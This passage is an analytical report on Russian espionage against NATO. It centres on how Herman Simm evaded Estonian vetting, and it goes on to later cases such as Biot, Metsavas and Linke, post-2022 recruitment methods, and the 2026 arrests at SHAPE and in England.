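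Judging each person fairly also requires good records. If a file had vanished from Bucharest but a copy survived in Moscow, Russian intelligence would know more about the applicant than the authority vetting him, and could threaten to expose whatever he had hidden. This is a reason to bar outright from NATO posts anyone who trained with the KGB or took part in operations against the alliance, even though that would be unfair to some loyal officers. Vetters could still judge people with less troubling histories individually. Neither approach would have stopped a young official with no communist past from selling secrets.

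In 2004, Watts judged the vetting of officials for access to NATO information particularly effective, because the new national authorities had copied NATO's procedures and NATO officials monitored their work. At the time, the head of Estonia's authority, Herman Simm, was spying for Russia.

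## How did Herman Simm spy for Russia while guarding NATO secrets?

Simm ran the office that confirmed Estonians' clearances to NATO and protected the alliance's papers in Estonia. From 1995 to 2008 he also worked for the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. The fullest official account is the Estonian Security Police's *Annual Review 2008* (2009). The service, often called KAPO, had been responsible for checking Simm's background and later arrested him, so it had reasons to play down its failure in vetting him and emphasize the arrest.

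### A policeman with a hidden past

Simm joined the police of Soviet Estonia in 1966, at 19. He was a chemistry student, and officers offered him a job after he helped them in a brawl outside a Tallinn cinema, according to the Der Spiegel article *New Documents Reveal Truth on NATO's 'Most Damaging' Spy* (Schmid and Ulrich, 2010). He joined the Communist Party, collected 44 medals and other awards, and became a colonel in 1990. From 1985 he was also a KGB informant who helped watch foreigners visiting Estonia, largely on his own initiative.

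Simm changed sides before the Soviet Union collapsed. When communist hardliners attacked the seat of government in Tallinn in May 1990, he organised its defence, and people celebrated him as a hero. In 1992 he swore an oath that he had never worked for the Soviet security services, which Estonian law then required of anyone seeking a high state post. The oath was false, but Estonia had no way to check it because the KGB had moved more than 17,000 agents' files to Russia in 1989 and 1990, according to The Ukrainian Week's *The Estonian Secret Services* (2013). Swearing falsely was a crime, so the Russians now had evidence that could have been used to prosecute Simm.

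In December 1994 Simm became head of the national police. He lost the job within six months over allegations of corruption, which he denied, and retired rather than accept a lower post. In July 1995 he travelled to Tunisia, where Valeri Zentsov, whom he knew from his KGB days, recruited him for the SVR.

Simm says he resisted until Zentsov threatened to reveal his KGB past. He gave in after four beers, on condition that he got his colonel's rank back. The Estonian Security Police reject the blackmail story and believe Simm accepted at once, because he resented his dismissal and wanted recognition and money. Simm had an obvious reason to prefer his own version, but both could be partly true, since Zentsov may have threatened a man who would have agreed anyway. NATO's investigators considered a third possibility, that Simm had never stopped working for Moscow and had stayed in Estonia to await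 a useful post.

Simm started work at the defence ministry almost immediately, on 3 August 1995, as head of a small analysis office. A year later he moved to the service that looked after the ministry's state secrets.

### Why the post mattered

In February 2001 Simm took charge of the ministry's new department for protecting state secrets. The Security Police date his time as head of the National Security Authority from June 2004, two months after Estonia joined NATO, though many accounts date it from his 2001 appointment. He stepped down in November 2006 and became an adviser to the ministry. He retired in March 2008 but kept his access to secrets until 13 May.

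Need-to-know rules hardly limited Simm, because his job was to protect everyone's papers. Leivat (2015) writes in *Portrait of a well placed mole, Herman Simm revisited* that Simm could see material that otherwise went only to the president, the prime minister, the foreign minister and the commander of the armed forces.

He also learned how the allies protected their secrets. He signed agreements on classified information with partner countries, oversaw the secure link to NATO and the European Union, and attended annual security conferences at SHAPE. The Russians were especially interested in encryption. Knowing how an encryption system works, and how people install and use it, might give Moscow more than a stolen defence plan would, because it could help Moscow attack every message sent through the system.

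Simm was valuable to Russia, thirdly, for his information about people. According to Leivat, he had instructions to answer up to 60 questions about each possible recruit, including any weakness for alcohol, gambling, women or cars. Officials who vet people for clearances ask many of the same questions. The Security Police found that he had collected personal data that could help Russia persuade other Estonians to commit treason. If Eva, the Czech logistics planner, had been Estonian, Simm could have told Moscow about her €40,000 debt. If the allies had pooled their vetting files, he might have been able to pass on similar information about citizens of other countries.

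In 2006 Simm attended a counterintelligence conference in Brunssum, in the Netherlands, where participants received a CD with the names of known and suspected spies and details of double agents. Schmid and Ulrich don't make clear whether these were Russians spying on NATO or for it, but the first is much more likely, because no service would hand out a list of its own agents at a conference. Simm gave the CD to his handler, who later told him that it had reached President Vladimir Putin's desk. Moscow could use the list to see which of its spies were under suspicion and withdraw them. Simm could presumably also check that his own name was not on it.

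### Juice cartons and a false Portuguese

Zentsov had been a KGB officer in Tallinn and lived in Estonia in the 1990s as a businessman. He told Simm to put rolls of film in empty drink cartons, crumple the cartons and throw them into park bins. They used each bin only once. The two men also met 16 times, in ten countries. In 1999 Estonia did not extend Zentsov's residence permit and deported him, but he remained Simm's handler until November 2001.

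His successor, Sergei Yakovlev, was an "illegal", a Russian intelligence officer who lives abroad under a false identity and without diplomatic immunity. He posed as Antonio de Jesus Amurett Graf, a Portuguese businessman living in Madrid. Yakovlev gave Simm a digital camera, a laptop, memory sticks and a pillbox with a false bottom for hiding memory cards.

To arrange a meeting, Simm used a payphone to send a number to Yakovlev's pager. The number was his identifier, 242, followed by 55 if he could come or 77 if there was a problem. At their first meeting, at a railway station on the edge of Tallinn, he carried a bag over his left shoulder to show it was safe to approach.

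After that they met abroad, 14 times in all. They avoided Britain because it had too many cameras, Norway because it was expensive, and Germany because Simm knew too many police officers there. The meetings usually coincided with Simm's business trips or holidays. Once Estonia had joined the European Union, an Estonian official could spend a few days in another member state without it seeming odd. NATO's old rule about trips to communist countries would not have exposed him either, because he met his handlers in friendly countries.

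Early reports also mentioned a converted radio, which investigators believed Simm used to send messages to his handler (Stark, 2008, *Estonian Spy Scandal Shakes NATO and EU*). But the Security Police listed no radio among the items found in his homes, which included cameras, memory sticks, a computer and possible hiding places for messages, and Schmid and Ulrich describe only the payphone and pager. He may have had a radio, but it was probably not his main means of contact.

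The SVR paid him about €1,000 a month, plus another €200 for health care and a €5,000 bonus for the CD. At that rate he would have earned roughly €100,000 under Yakovlev alone. Investigators could prove payments of 1.3 million Estonian kroons, or about €83,000.

The Russians also appealed to his vanity. In February 2006 he received an Estonian state decoration at the presidential palace. The same year Yakovlev showed him a Russian medal on a computer screen and told him he was now a major general. At their last meeting Yakovlev admitted that neither the medals nor the rank existed.

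### How Yakovlev led investigators to Simm

Several services claim a part in finding Simm, and all their accounts begin with Yakovlev. According to 15min's *Information collected by Lithuania's SSD helped Estonians catch a spy* (2012), Dainius Dabašinskas, a former deputy head of Lithuania's security service, said his officers were watching Yakovlev's contacts in Lithuania when they learned that he was also in contact with Simm. The Ukrainian Week reports that American counterintelligence had taken an interest in "Graf" and that Western services tipped off the Estonians. Both accounts could be true, since more than one service may have been following Yakovlev.

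Yakovlev's first mistake was to use one identity for too many purposes. NATO believed he ran a network in the Baltic states, so a service that noticed him with one contact could follow him to the others. He also tried to make new contacts in Estonia, and some of the people he approached reported him to the Security Police.

The Security Police opened a criminal case on 26 May 2008 and put Simm under surveillance. The FBI and the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, also took part in the investigation. Leivat writes that Simm sensed something was wrong and asked the Russians to get him out, but that they refused. On 16 September Yakovlev rang Simm's mobile phone to cancel a meeting because he was ill. The police already suspected Simm, but their recording of the call gave them evidence of a direct link between him and Yakovlev. The written instructions in Simm's country house, which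 had Yakovlev's DNA on them, also linked the two men.

Police arrested Simm on 19 September outside a shopping centre near Tallinn, where he had gone to buy a cake for his stepmother. Some newspapers give 21 September, the date of the court's arrest warrant. He confessed immediately. Yakovlev disappeared, and reports that he had defected or was under arrest remain unconfirmed.

On 25 February 2009 a court in Tallinn sentenced Simm to 12 and a half years in prison, close to the maximum of 15, and ordered him to pay about €1.3 million in damages. Prosecutors dropped the case against his wife, Heete, for lack of evidence. Simm had agreed to a plea bargain, which avoided a trial that might have taken a year in the first court alone. It also meant fewer people needed clearances to see the evidence.

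Courts rejected several requests for Simm's parole before one in Tartu released him in December 2019, when he was 72. The Tartu court considered his age, his health and his lack of access to secrets, and thought he was very unlikely to offend again, according to The Baltic Times' *Estonian court decides to release traitor Herman Simm from jail* (2019). The prison and the prosecutor's office supported his release. Estonia's foreign minister, Urmas Reinsalu, was among the politicians who called it incomprehensible, ERR News' *Convicted traitor Herman Simm released early from prison* (2019) reports.

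### How much he gave away

Press reports disagree about the number of pages. Associated Press (2019) gives more than 2,000, while Maclean's' *Simm sold 3,000 pages of intelligence to the Russians* gives nearly 3,000. The Security Police counted documents instead. These are the minimum numbers they established:

| Origin | Restricted | Confidential | Secret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian state secrets | 4 | 1 | 19 | 24 |
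| Secrets of NATO, the EU and other states | 82 | 247 | 33 | 362 |
| Internal defence ministry papers, from September 2001 | – | – | – | 2,908 |

The figure of nearly 3,000 pages probably comes from the 2,908 internal papers, which were for official use but not state secrets. The source of the lower figure is unclear. There is no reliable page count, so the best summary is at least 386 classified documents and about 2,900 internal ones.

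NATO's own 141-page assessment is much graver. It remains classified, but Schmid and Ulrich describe parts of it. They report that Simm had access to most of the classified NATO documents Estonia received and is believed to have passed on thousands of them. The losses included intelligence reports on terrorism, secret military plans and counterespionage, as well as details of how NATO buys, installs and uses its encryption systems. The assessment describes the alliance as "more vulnerable to cyber threats and attacks" and Simm as the "most damaging" spy in its history.

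The counts of thousands of NATO documents and 362 probably differ because they served different purposes. A court needs proof that a spy took a particular document, while officials deciding which codes and plans are still safe have to assume that he took anything he could have copied.

Even so, the claim that Simm did more damage than any earlier spy is questionable. Rainer Rupp, who spied for East Germany, took 1,737 documents from NATO headquarters, some of them COSMIC TOP SECRET, while the Security Police's count for Simm includes nothing above SECRET. If Simm did more harm, it was probably through the encryption details and the CD, or through papers that investigators could not trace.

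Estonian officials gave a milder account. Raivo Aeg, the head of the Security Police, said that Simm had partially compromised some communications and data systems, but that nothing would need rebuilding from scratch. Lobjakas (2009) adds in *Estonia, NATO Weigh Damage Done By Russian Mole* that the larger allies filter the intelligence they give NATO, which would have limited what Simm could see. Officials also told Lobjakas that the case had not exposed any allied agents. Aeg had an interest in reassuring the allies, but investigators may also have known less when he spoke, a year before Der Spiegel described the NATO assessment.

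Some of the dramatic claims are doubtful. Stark reported that Simm had passed on NATO analyses of the war in Georgia, but the war began in August 2008, three months after he lost his access. Schmid and Ulrich cite the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia as evidence of the danger, but they don't show that Simm's information helped the attackers.

### What each check would have needed to find

| When | Check | What could have stopped him |
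|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Oath about work for Soviet services | His KGB file, or testimony from someone who knew of his work |
| 1995 | Background check for the ministry and his first clearance | The same evidence, proof of corruption, or knowledge of the meeting in Tunisia |
| Before Estonia joined NATO | Review of Estonia's security system by NATO experts | Nothing, unless they had also investigated Simm himself |
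| Early 2007 | Renewed clearance | Payments or property he could not explain, or his meetings with Yakovlev |

Simm was most vulnerable in 1995, when he had just lost a senior post over alleged corruption and had reason to resent the state. But the law required the Security Police to vet him within only ten days and to justify any refusal with evidence that would stand up in court, and they found none.

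The Security Police also say that Simm had not yet been recruited at the time of the check. That could be true only if the check was finished before his trip to Tunisia in July. He started at the ministry in August and received his first clearance on 29 November, when by his own account he had been a Russian agent for about four months.

Watching Zentsov might have worked better than questioning Simm. Zentsov was a career KGB officer who stayed in Estonia until 1999 and apparently held some of his meetings with Simm there. But the Security Police were then a young service, staffed largely by recent students, and would have had many other former KGB officers to watch.

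Checks by other countries did not expose Simm either. Leivat reports that Finland, Denmark, Germany, Norway, Britain and the United States all vetted him. It is not clear how, but none of them could have found his KGB file in Estonia, because it was in Russia. Repeating a check adds little when the same document is missing each time. The BND reportedly also paid him for information about Russians and criminal gangs in the Baltic states, so German officers dealt with him directly and still seem to have noticed nothing.

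Estonia's interior minister, Jüri Pihl, said Simm had passed "very serious checks" in the first half of 2007 (Withers, 2008, *Simm had security clearance in 2007*). He said any sign of trouble with Simm's finances would have led to a closer look. Yet Lobjakas points out that Simm owned about half a dozen properties, collected paintings and took frequent holidays. Pihl had led the Security Police in their early years, so he was partly defending his own former service.

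A thorough check of Simm's finances would probably have had the best chance of ending his access, though it might not have revealed that he was a spy. The Russian payments that investigators could prove averaged little more than €500 a month over 13 years, which was not enough to buy the houses. An accountant might have found the German payments, or evidence of corruption, without suspecting Russia. Under NATO's present criteria, unexplained wealth is reason enough to refuse a clearance, whatever its source.

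Simm's position created a further weakness because the National Security Authority, which he ran, answered NATO's requests to confirm Estonians' clearances, presumably including any about him.

### What changed afterwards

Estonia's clearest reforms were to its criminal law. According to KAPO (2020), the Simm case led to some of the changes, including a new section on activities against the state. In 2019 parliament widened that section to cover anyone who establishes or maintains a relationship with a foreign service in order to commit a crime against Estonia. Another new offence covers any help to a foreign intelligence service that harms Estonia's security, even if the information was not secret. If Simm were tried today, prosecutors might therefore need to prove only that he worked with Yakovlev in order to commit a crime against Estonia, not which documents he handed over.

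In January 2009 the Security Police took over background checks in the armed forces from the General Staff, which left only two agencies doing such checks in Estonia. The change may have been planned before Simm's arrest. The Security Police also promised to fix the weak points the case had revealed in the protection of NATO information, but did not say what they were. In 2010 the National Security Authority was still part of the defence ministry.

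NATO has published even less. The NATO Office of Security led an inquiry in Tallinn, and Stark reported that officials expected far-reaching changes to how secrets were handled and a search for other leaks in eastern Europe. Neither the changes nor the search has been publicly confirmed. NATO cancelled the accreditation of two Russian diplomats in 2009. Its 2020 rules still let the parent nation decide each clearance, so an ally today would depend on an official in Simm's position much as it did in 2004.

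Estonia's government argued that the case had improved its standing. Peeter Kuimet, a defence ministry spokesman, said that detecting Simm and helping to investigate him showed Estonia was a responsible ally (Withers, 2008, *Defense Ministry pressured as US investigates Simm*). The Security Police called the case the best proof of how good their counterintelligence officers were.

The argument is fair about what happened after May 2008. Estonia arrested a senior official, told the public and its allies, and convicted him within six months. The argument is less convincing about the previous 13 years, especially as the first lead seems to have come from abroad. A Brussels official told Stark that the allies had to assume Russia had "a number of Simms" in the Baltic states. Estonia has since convicted several more people of treason, including Aleksei Dressen in 2012 and Vladimir Veitman in 2013.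 The Russians had recruited both in 2002, while Simm was in charge of protecting the defence ministry's secrets.

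## Whom has Russia recruited among officials with NATO access since 2014?

Since 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea, courts in Portugal, Estonia and Italy have each convicted an official of passing NATO secrets to Russia. Germany and France have each opened a case against another officer, but no verdict in either case is publicly known. Only the French officer worked for NATO itself. The other four read secret papers while working for their own countries' services, as most people with access to NATO material do.

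### A Portuguese intelligence officer

Frederico Carvalhão Gil worked for the SIS, Portugal's domestic intelligence service. In May 2016 police arrested him in a café in Rome with Sergey Pozdnyakov, whom Portuguese prosecutors describe as an officer of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. The Portugal News reported that the CIA and the Portuguese police had jointly investigated Gil for months, and that Portuguese officers followed him to Italy.

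Prosecutors said the SVR had recruited Gil for money and he had met his Russian contact three times. The Moscow Times' *Russian Citizen Detained on Spy Charges in Italy* (2016), citing a British newspaper, reported that Gil received €10,000 for each document and had been meeting the Russian regularly since 2014. It isn't clear why he wanted the money.

In February 2018 a Lisbon court sentenced him behind closed doors to seven years and four months in prison for spying and corruption. He had sold NATO documents and tried to sell the personal details of a deputy director of his own service, according to Portugal Resident's *Closed judgement sees spy condemned to seven years four months in jail*. His lawyer called the accusations ridiculous and said he would appeal. Portugal also wanted to try Pozdnyakov, but Italian judges found no case against him over the same meeting and freed him.

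### An Estonian major and his father

Deniss Metsavas, a major in the Estonian army, gave Estonian and NATO secrets to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, for about ten years. Estonian police arrested him in September 2018. In February 2019, a court sentenced him to 15 and a half years in prison and his father, Pjotr Volin, to six, as Estonian World's *A former Estonian military officer found guilty of treason* reports. Volin had worked for the GRU for about half as long as his son.

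The GRU recruited Metsavas when he was 29, several years before the annexation of Crimea. He later told The Atlantic that he had spent a night with a woman in Smolensk, Russia, and that men who said they were police then threatened him with a rape charge. Like Herman Simm's claim that the SVR blackmailed him, this story makes the spy look better. But Arnold Sinisalu, the head of Estonia's security service, also hinted at a trap. According to the Estonian-Canadian news site eesti.ca, he said that Metsavas had become entangled through his own behaviour until he had no choice but to cooperate.

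Sinisalu advised officials to report any approach by the GRU immediately. To do that, Metsavas would have had to tell his superiors about an incident that could have ended his career, and he had more to confess the longer he waited. An investigator could hardly have discovered the incident without his help, because the only records were presumably in Russia.

### The security officer who photographed his own files

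Walter Biot, an Italian navy captain, worked in the strategic analysis section of the defence staff in Rome and was also the section's security officer. *Lo spionaggio militare e il caso Walter Biot* (Bissattini, 2026) reconstructs the case from the court judgments.

In March 2021 Italy's domestic intelligence service warned of a possible leak, and the defence staff hid a camera in Biot's office. On three days out of ten, it filmed him photographing papers and a computer screen with his phone. He wrapped the memory card in the leaflet from a box of medicine and put it back in the box. On the evening of 30 March police followed him to a meeting with Dmitry Ostroukhov, a diplomat at the Russian embassy. They found the card on Ostroukhov, and €5,000 in a second box of the same medicine in Biot's car.

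The card held 181 pictures of 19 documents. Thirteen were classified, including nine from NATO, and seven of those nine were NATO SECRET. They included reviews of naval missions, risk assessments for certain operations, and details of what each ally contributed to air patrols.

Biot was entitled to read everything he photographed, so a computer log of the files he opened might have looked normal, and it would not have recorded him photographing the screen. NATO bans phones in specially secured rooms, but many people read NATO papers in ordinary national offices like his. A phone ban in those offices would have made his method harder, though the section's security officer might have been responsible for enforcing it.

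At the trial, Biot's lawyers objected that they could not see everything on the card. The contents mattered because if the card had been empty, Biot would have defrauded the Russians of €5,000 rather than spied for them. The judges relied on officers who had examined the card and could describe the kinds of documents it held without revealing the details. The video also showed NATO's logo on some of the papers. The judges thought it unnecessary to use NATO's procedure for releasing documents to a court.

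Biot's wife, Claudia Carbonara, told an Italian newspaper that he had been "desperate" for money, according to the defence news site SpaceWar. Military and ordinary courts each convicted him, because Italian law treats spying on military secrets and the broader offence of political or military espionage as separate crimes. The military sentence of 29 years and two months became final in November 2024. Maciocchi reports in *Walter Biot, 20-year sentence for espionage confirmed* that in May 2026 Italy's highest court also confirmed a 20-year sentence from the ordinary courts.

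### A German trial in its fourth year

Carsten Linke, whom German authorities call Carsten L., was a senior officer in the technical section of Germany's BND intelligence service. German federal prosecutors' *Indictment Filed on Counts of Suspected Treason* (Generalbundesanwalt, 2023) alleges that in September 2022 Linke and Arthur E., a businessman, agreed with a Russian entrepreneur to obtain BND material for the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Linke allegedly supplied nine documents on a project to gather intelligence by technical means, which Arthur E. took to Moscow. Arthur E. allegedly returned with a list of questions from the FSB, and Linke answered them. Prosecutors say the FSB paid Linke at least €450,000 and Arthur E. at least €400,000.

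Linke denies spying and told the court in April 2024 that he was recruiting a Russian source for Germany, according to DW's *German intel officer denies spying for Russia* (2024). Arthur E. told investigators that he thought he was working on a BND operation. If the court believes Linke, the trips to Moscow could have been part of an attempt to gain the FSB's trust, but he would still have to explain the secret documents and the cash.

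German investigators reportedly found no debts, but they did find flyers from the far-right party Alternative for Germany, and Linke had told colleagues that the country was deteriorating. *A Russian mole in Germany sows suspicions at home, and beyond* (Solomon, Schuetze and Barnes, 2023) adds that he could see reports from American and British services and had just been promoted to head the BND's personnel security checks. In that post he could have learned which colleagues had debts or secrets, the kind of information Simm collected for the SVR.

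The trial began in December 2023 and has hearings scheduled until the end of June 2027. *Wenn es vor Gericht hoch her geht* (Stöber, 2026) describes a hearing in late November at which a BND technician admitted knowing something that he had left out of his first testimony. The judges then excluded the public to protect secrets, so outsiders can't tell whether the admission helps Linke or the prosecution.

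### The French officer in Naples

In August 2020 France's defence minister, Florence Parly, confirmed that a senior officer was facing legal proceedings over a security breach. He was a lieutenant-colonel posted to NATO in Italy, reportedly in Naples, where the alliance has a major military headquarters. French authorities arrested him while he was on holiday in France, according to DW's *France arrests top officer over Russian-linked 'breach'* (2020).

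The accusations include giving information to a foreign power. SpaceWar cites a French radio report that he spoke Russian and that someone had seen him in Italy with a GRU officer. He would have needed a French clearance for a post like this. His name, his response to the charges and the outcome do not appear to be public.

### Spies with less certain NATO access

Several other people convicted of spying came from partner countries, or it is uncertain whether they had access to NATO papers. An Austrian colonel spied for the GRU for 25 years, including during an assignment with NATO, according to ClearanceJobs, an American trade site. Austria is not a NATO member, but its officers serve in some NATO missions. The colonel reportedly passed on personal information about his NATO colleagues. An Austrian court sentenced him to three years and released him because he had already served most of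 the term.

In May 2026 a Vienna court convicted Egisto Ott, a former Austrian intelligence officer. Brussels Signal (2026) reports that he had analysed the flaws in a murder a Russian operative committed in a Berlin park in 2019, and had made proposals for future killings. Ott denies the charges, and his lawyer announced an appeal.

Thomas H., a captain in the German military's procurement office, offered his services to Russia. In May 2023 he gave internal documents to the Russian consulate in Bonn, and a year later a court sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. He said he had been in a very poor psychological state and feared a nuclear war over Ukraine. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *German military officer given 3.5 years in prison for spying for Russia* (2024), he hoped to learn of any Russian strike early enough to get his family to safety, but the consulate never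 answered him. Vetting might detect debts, but it could easily miss a fear like this if it arose after the check.

In October 2026 German police detained August Hanning, who led the BND until 2005, but his case does not belong in the Russian count. Prosecutors suspect that he paid a former aide for about 2,000 BND documents to use in his consulting business. He allegedly prepared a report for at least one foreign service, but The Insider's *Former German intelligence head arrested on suspicion of espionage* (2026) cites media reports that the service was not Russian.

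### A jeweller among the officers

In 2022 the investigative group Bellingcat identified a woman known as Maria Adela Kuhfeldt Rivera, who had lived in Naples as a jewellery designer, as Olga Kolobova, a GRU officer. She claimed to have a Peruvian mother and a German father, and she needed no clearance to become secretary of a local Lions Club that NATO officers had founded. She flew to Moscow in September 2018, a day after journalists published details of the passports that two GRU officers had used in the poisoning in Salisbury, England. Her passport number was from a series similar to theirs.

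She has not stood trial, and Bellingcat did not establish which secrets she obtained, if any. But even without seeing a document, she could have learned at charity dinners who was lonely, who drank and who was about to take a more important post. The officers she met had clearances, but their governments had no reason to vet their friends.

Russia still invests in people like her. CREOGN's *Russian clandestine action*, a note from a French gendarmerie research centre, describes two SVR officers who posed as Argentines and went to Russia in a prisoner exchange in August 2024. Their children, aged 8 and 11, spoke Spanish and had not known their parents were Russian.

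### A judge who heard clearance disputes

Tomasz Szmydt, a judge at an administrative court in Warsaw, heard cases brought by people whom Poland had refused a security clearance. In May 2024 he appeared in Minsk and asked Belarus for asylum. He said he was protesting against Poland's policy towards Belarus and Russia. Polish prosecutors opened an espionage investigation within days.

If Szmydt was a spy, his files could have been more useful than many military papers. A refused applicant's file might describe an affair, a gambling debt or a relative in Russia, and it would also identify someone with a recent grievance against the state.

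Polish judges are exempt from the ordinary security investigation, as NATO's rules allow. The exemption protects their independence, but it meant the state examined Szmydt less closely than the people whose cases he judged. A court could reduce this risk, without vetting its judges, by removing from case files the names and private details that a dispute does not depend on.

### What the cases have in common

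The table compares the five main cases. The entries for Linke and the French officer rest on accusations that no court is known to have upheld.

| Person | Cleared before the contact began? | Reported pressure or motive | What first drew attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carvalhão Gil | Yes | Money | Not public |
| Metsavas | Unclear | A compromising incident | Not public |
| Biot | Almost certainly | Money troubles | A warning from Italian intelligence |
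| Linke | Yes | Political grievance; no known debts | A tip from an allied service |
| French officer | Presumably | Not public | Not public; reportedly seen with a GRU officer |

Four of the five probably held a clearance before they had any contact with Russian intelligence, so their first checks could have revealed a weakness but not an existing relationship with Russia. Metsavas may be the exception, since he was still a student at a military college when the GRU recruited him.

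Three of the five had a reported difficulty: Biot's money troubles, Metsavas's compromising incident and Linke's political anger. Only two of these would have been visible to others. Biot's bank records might have shown his money troubles, but NATO's minimum check for a NATO SECRET clearance does not include finances. Linke's colleagues heard his complaints, but many loyal officials dislike their government, and a service that investigated all of them would soon be vetting people on how they vote.

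A tip from a friendly Western service helped identify Linke, according to Der Spiegel, cited by Reuters, and the CIA helped investigate Gil. Surveillance provided decisive evidence against Gil and Biot. None of the five is known to have been discovered through a renewed background check. During the Cold War most leads came from defectors, and this may still be partly true, because governments rarely reveal how a tip began.

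The payments varied widely. Biot's €5,000 came to about €260 per document, while Gil reportedly received €10,000 for each. If the charges against Linke are true, the FSB paid him about €50,000 per document, though he also answered questions. Simm earned about €1,000 a month. Unexplained wealth would therefore be a much better warning sign in some cases than in others, since Biot could have spent his €5,000 on household bills without anyone noticing.

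This comparison can include only spies who were caught, and they may differ from the rest. Surveillance is good at catching people who meet a Russian and hand over documents for cash. A spy who doesn't need money and meets his handler once a year on holiday may stay hidden, so greed and debt could look more common among spies than they are. Estonia's many convictions could mean that it has more spies than its neighbours or that it is better at finding them. Five cases are too few to correct for these problems.

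### Recruitment after the expulsions of 2022

Ostroukhov could collect Biot's memory card because he was a diplomat in Rome. Russian intelligence officers have long worked from embassies, where immunity protects them from prosecution. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, European governments expelled hundreds of Russian officials, many of them suspected intelligence officers. Those who remained probably faced closer surveillance.

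Russia has partly replaced them with amateurs. Recruiters offer small jobs on messaging apps such as Telegram, often for a few hundred euros and often without revealing who is paying. The recruit might photograph a railway line or set fire to a warehouse. The title of the CREOGN note calls this "uberization", after the company that hires drivers one trip at a time. Losing a recruit does Russia little harm, because he has never met an intelligence officer and knows almost nothing.

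German courts have tried several people accused of such low-level work, though they were not necessarily recruited online. In August 2026 a Stuttgart court convicted one Ukrainian and acquitted two others, according to n-tv's *Oberlandesgericht verurteilt Ukrainer wegen Agententätigkeit* (2026). Prosecutors had accused the three of sending parcels with GPS trackers towards Ukraine to learn the delivery company's routes. In October 2025 a Munich court sentenced a German-Russian man, who denied all the charges, to six years in prison in a sabotage trial, according to The Local's *German-Russian jailed for six years in Munich sabotage trial* (2025).

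This method works poorly for obtaining NATO secrets. Unlike posting a parcel, opening a NATO SECRET file requires access that few people have, and those people have a career and their freedom to lose. A sensible official would not send secrets to an anonymous account for €500. The Russians would have doubts too, since someone claiming online to be a NATO officer might work for a counterintelligence service. Each side needs some assurance about the other, which usually takes a meeting or a mutual acquaintance.

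Online contact is more useful for finding such people. A recruiter can learn from social media who works at a headquarters, who has just divorced and who feels passed over for promotion. He could also pose as a consultant and pay an officer for a harmless report on European defence, then ask for something slightly more sensitive. The officer might break the rules before he suspected who was paying him.

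Russia can still recruit without an embassy. Its officers can meet officials in other countries, as Simm's handlers did, or recruit people who visit Russia. According to the Estonian Internal Security Service's *The court convicted Viatcheslav Morozov of intelligence activity*, Russian officers recruited Morozov, an academic later convicted in Estonia, while he was at university, and the GRU ordered him to begin active work when he moved to Estonia. The service warned that Russian intelligence officers also teach at universities and recruit there.

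Russia can also use couriers. The alleged operation involving Linke took place in autumn 2022, months after Germany expelled 40 Russians as suspected spies. According to the indictment, Arthur E. carried the material to Moscow himself, and Linke arranged for him to avoid customs when he returned with the cash.

Linke reportedly met Arthur E., a German citizen who had served in the German army, at a sports club festival in a small Bavarian town. NATO countries train cleared staff to be careful around Russian officials, so an officer would probably report a dinner invitation from a Russian attaché, but few would think to report a meeting like Linke's.

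## Who investigates and prosecutes a suspected spy at a NATO headquarters?

Two governments usually have a claim to such a case. The host country can act because the alleged spying took place on its territory, and the suspect's own country can act because it granted the security clearance and may have lost its secrets. In 2026, Belgium kept a Canadian suspect in its own courts, while Britain handed an American suspect to the US military. Another case that became public that year led to no arrest, but a Spanish officer lost his clearance and his post.

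### A Canadian intern in Belgium

In July 2025 a Canadian woman in her thirties, whom Belgian media call Claire Z., began a six-month internship at SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters near Mons. She had undergone background checks in Canada. SHAPE renewed the placement for six months in early 2026. A security source told Reuters that she worked in the IT department. The level of her clearance, if she had one, is not public.

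Her behaviour reportedly worried SHAPE's security staff. According to *Suspected NATO spy placed under house arrest in Belgium as prosecutors appeal* (The Brussels Times, 2026), which relays an investigation by Le Soir and other media, she seemed too curious, gave colleagues contradictory accounts of her frequent trips abroad, and turned up in restricted and secluded parts of the base. In April 2026, after an alarm emptied the headquarters, someone allegedly saw her lingering near the offices of the Supreme Allied Commander Europe. *Suspected NATO spy might not have acted alone* (The Brussels Times, 2026) adds that she had attracted the attention of Allied Command Counterintelligence, which was in contact with Belgium's military intelligence service, the SGRS, after the April incident.

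All of this could be innocent, since interns are supposed to be curious and people end up in odd places during an evacuation. Together the reports were a good reason to look more closely, but they don't show that she gave anything to anyone. Investigators have not published their evidence.

The SGRS made its own inquiry and passed the file to the federal prosecutor's office, which handles suspected espionage in Belgium. ABC News' *Intern arrested in Belgium on suspicion of spying inside NATO military headquarters* (2026) reports that police searched the intern's home and workplace inside SHAPE on 23 July 2026. The federal police of Charleroi led the operation, with help from computer crime and forensic specialists. Police arrested her the next day on suspicion of spying for a third country and belonging to a criminal organisation.

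She denies the allegations. Prosecutors have not named the country. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that the authorities suspect China. The Chinese embassy replied that no official institution has publicly established such a link. A SHAPE spokesperson said there was no sign of any effect on NATO's readiness or command arrangements, but that does not rule out missing documents.

Belgian courts have reviewed her detention several times. An appeals court extended it by a month at the end of August, according to The Brussels Times' *SHAPE intern suspected of spying remains in custody* (2026). On 25 November a court ruled that she could wait at home with an electronic tag. Prosecutors appealed, and said on 26 November that she would stay in jail until a court heard the appeal in early December (The News International's *NATO intern suspected of spying remains in Belgian jail pending appeal*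 (2026)). Some headlines described her as under house arrest because of the 25 November ruling.

The prosecutors have not said publicly why they oppose the tag. One possible reason is that strangers reportedly broke into her student accommodation after the police search, and someone changed the passwords to several of her social media accounts while she was in custody. Detectives suspect she may have had accomplices, who could reach her more easily at home than in prison.

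Canada does not appear to have contested Belgium's right to try her. Her second six months were due to end at about the time of the arrest. If she had already gone home, Belgium would have had to ask Canada to extradite one of its own citizens.

### An American officer in England

British police arrested Lieutenant Colonel Brandon Tyner, a human resources officer in the US Army, near Gloucester on 10 November 2026 on suspicion of helping Russia. He worked in Gloucestershire at the headquarters of NATO's Allied Rapid Reaction Corps, which Britain leads and 20 nations contribute to. Miller (2026), in *UK police arrest senior US Army soldier over suspected Russia espionage*, reports that the police relied on sections 1 and 3 of Britain's National Security Act 2023, which cover obtaining or disclosing protected information and assisting a foreign intelligence service.

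The arrest followed a joint investigation by British and American services. FBI director Kash Patel named MI5 and the US Army's counterintelligence command among those involved, but he named no NATO body.

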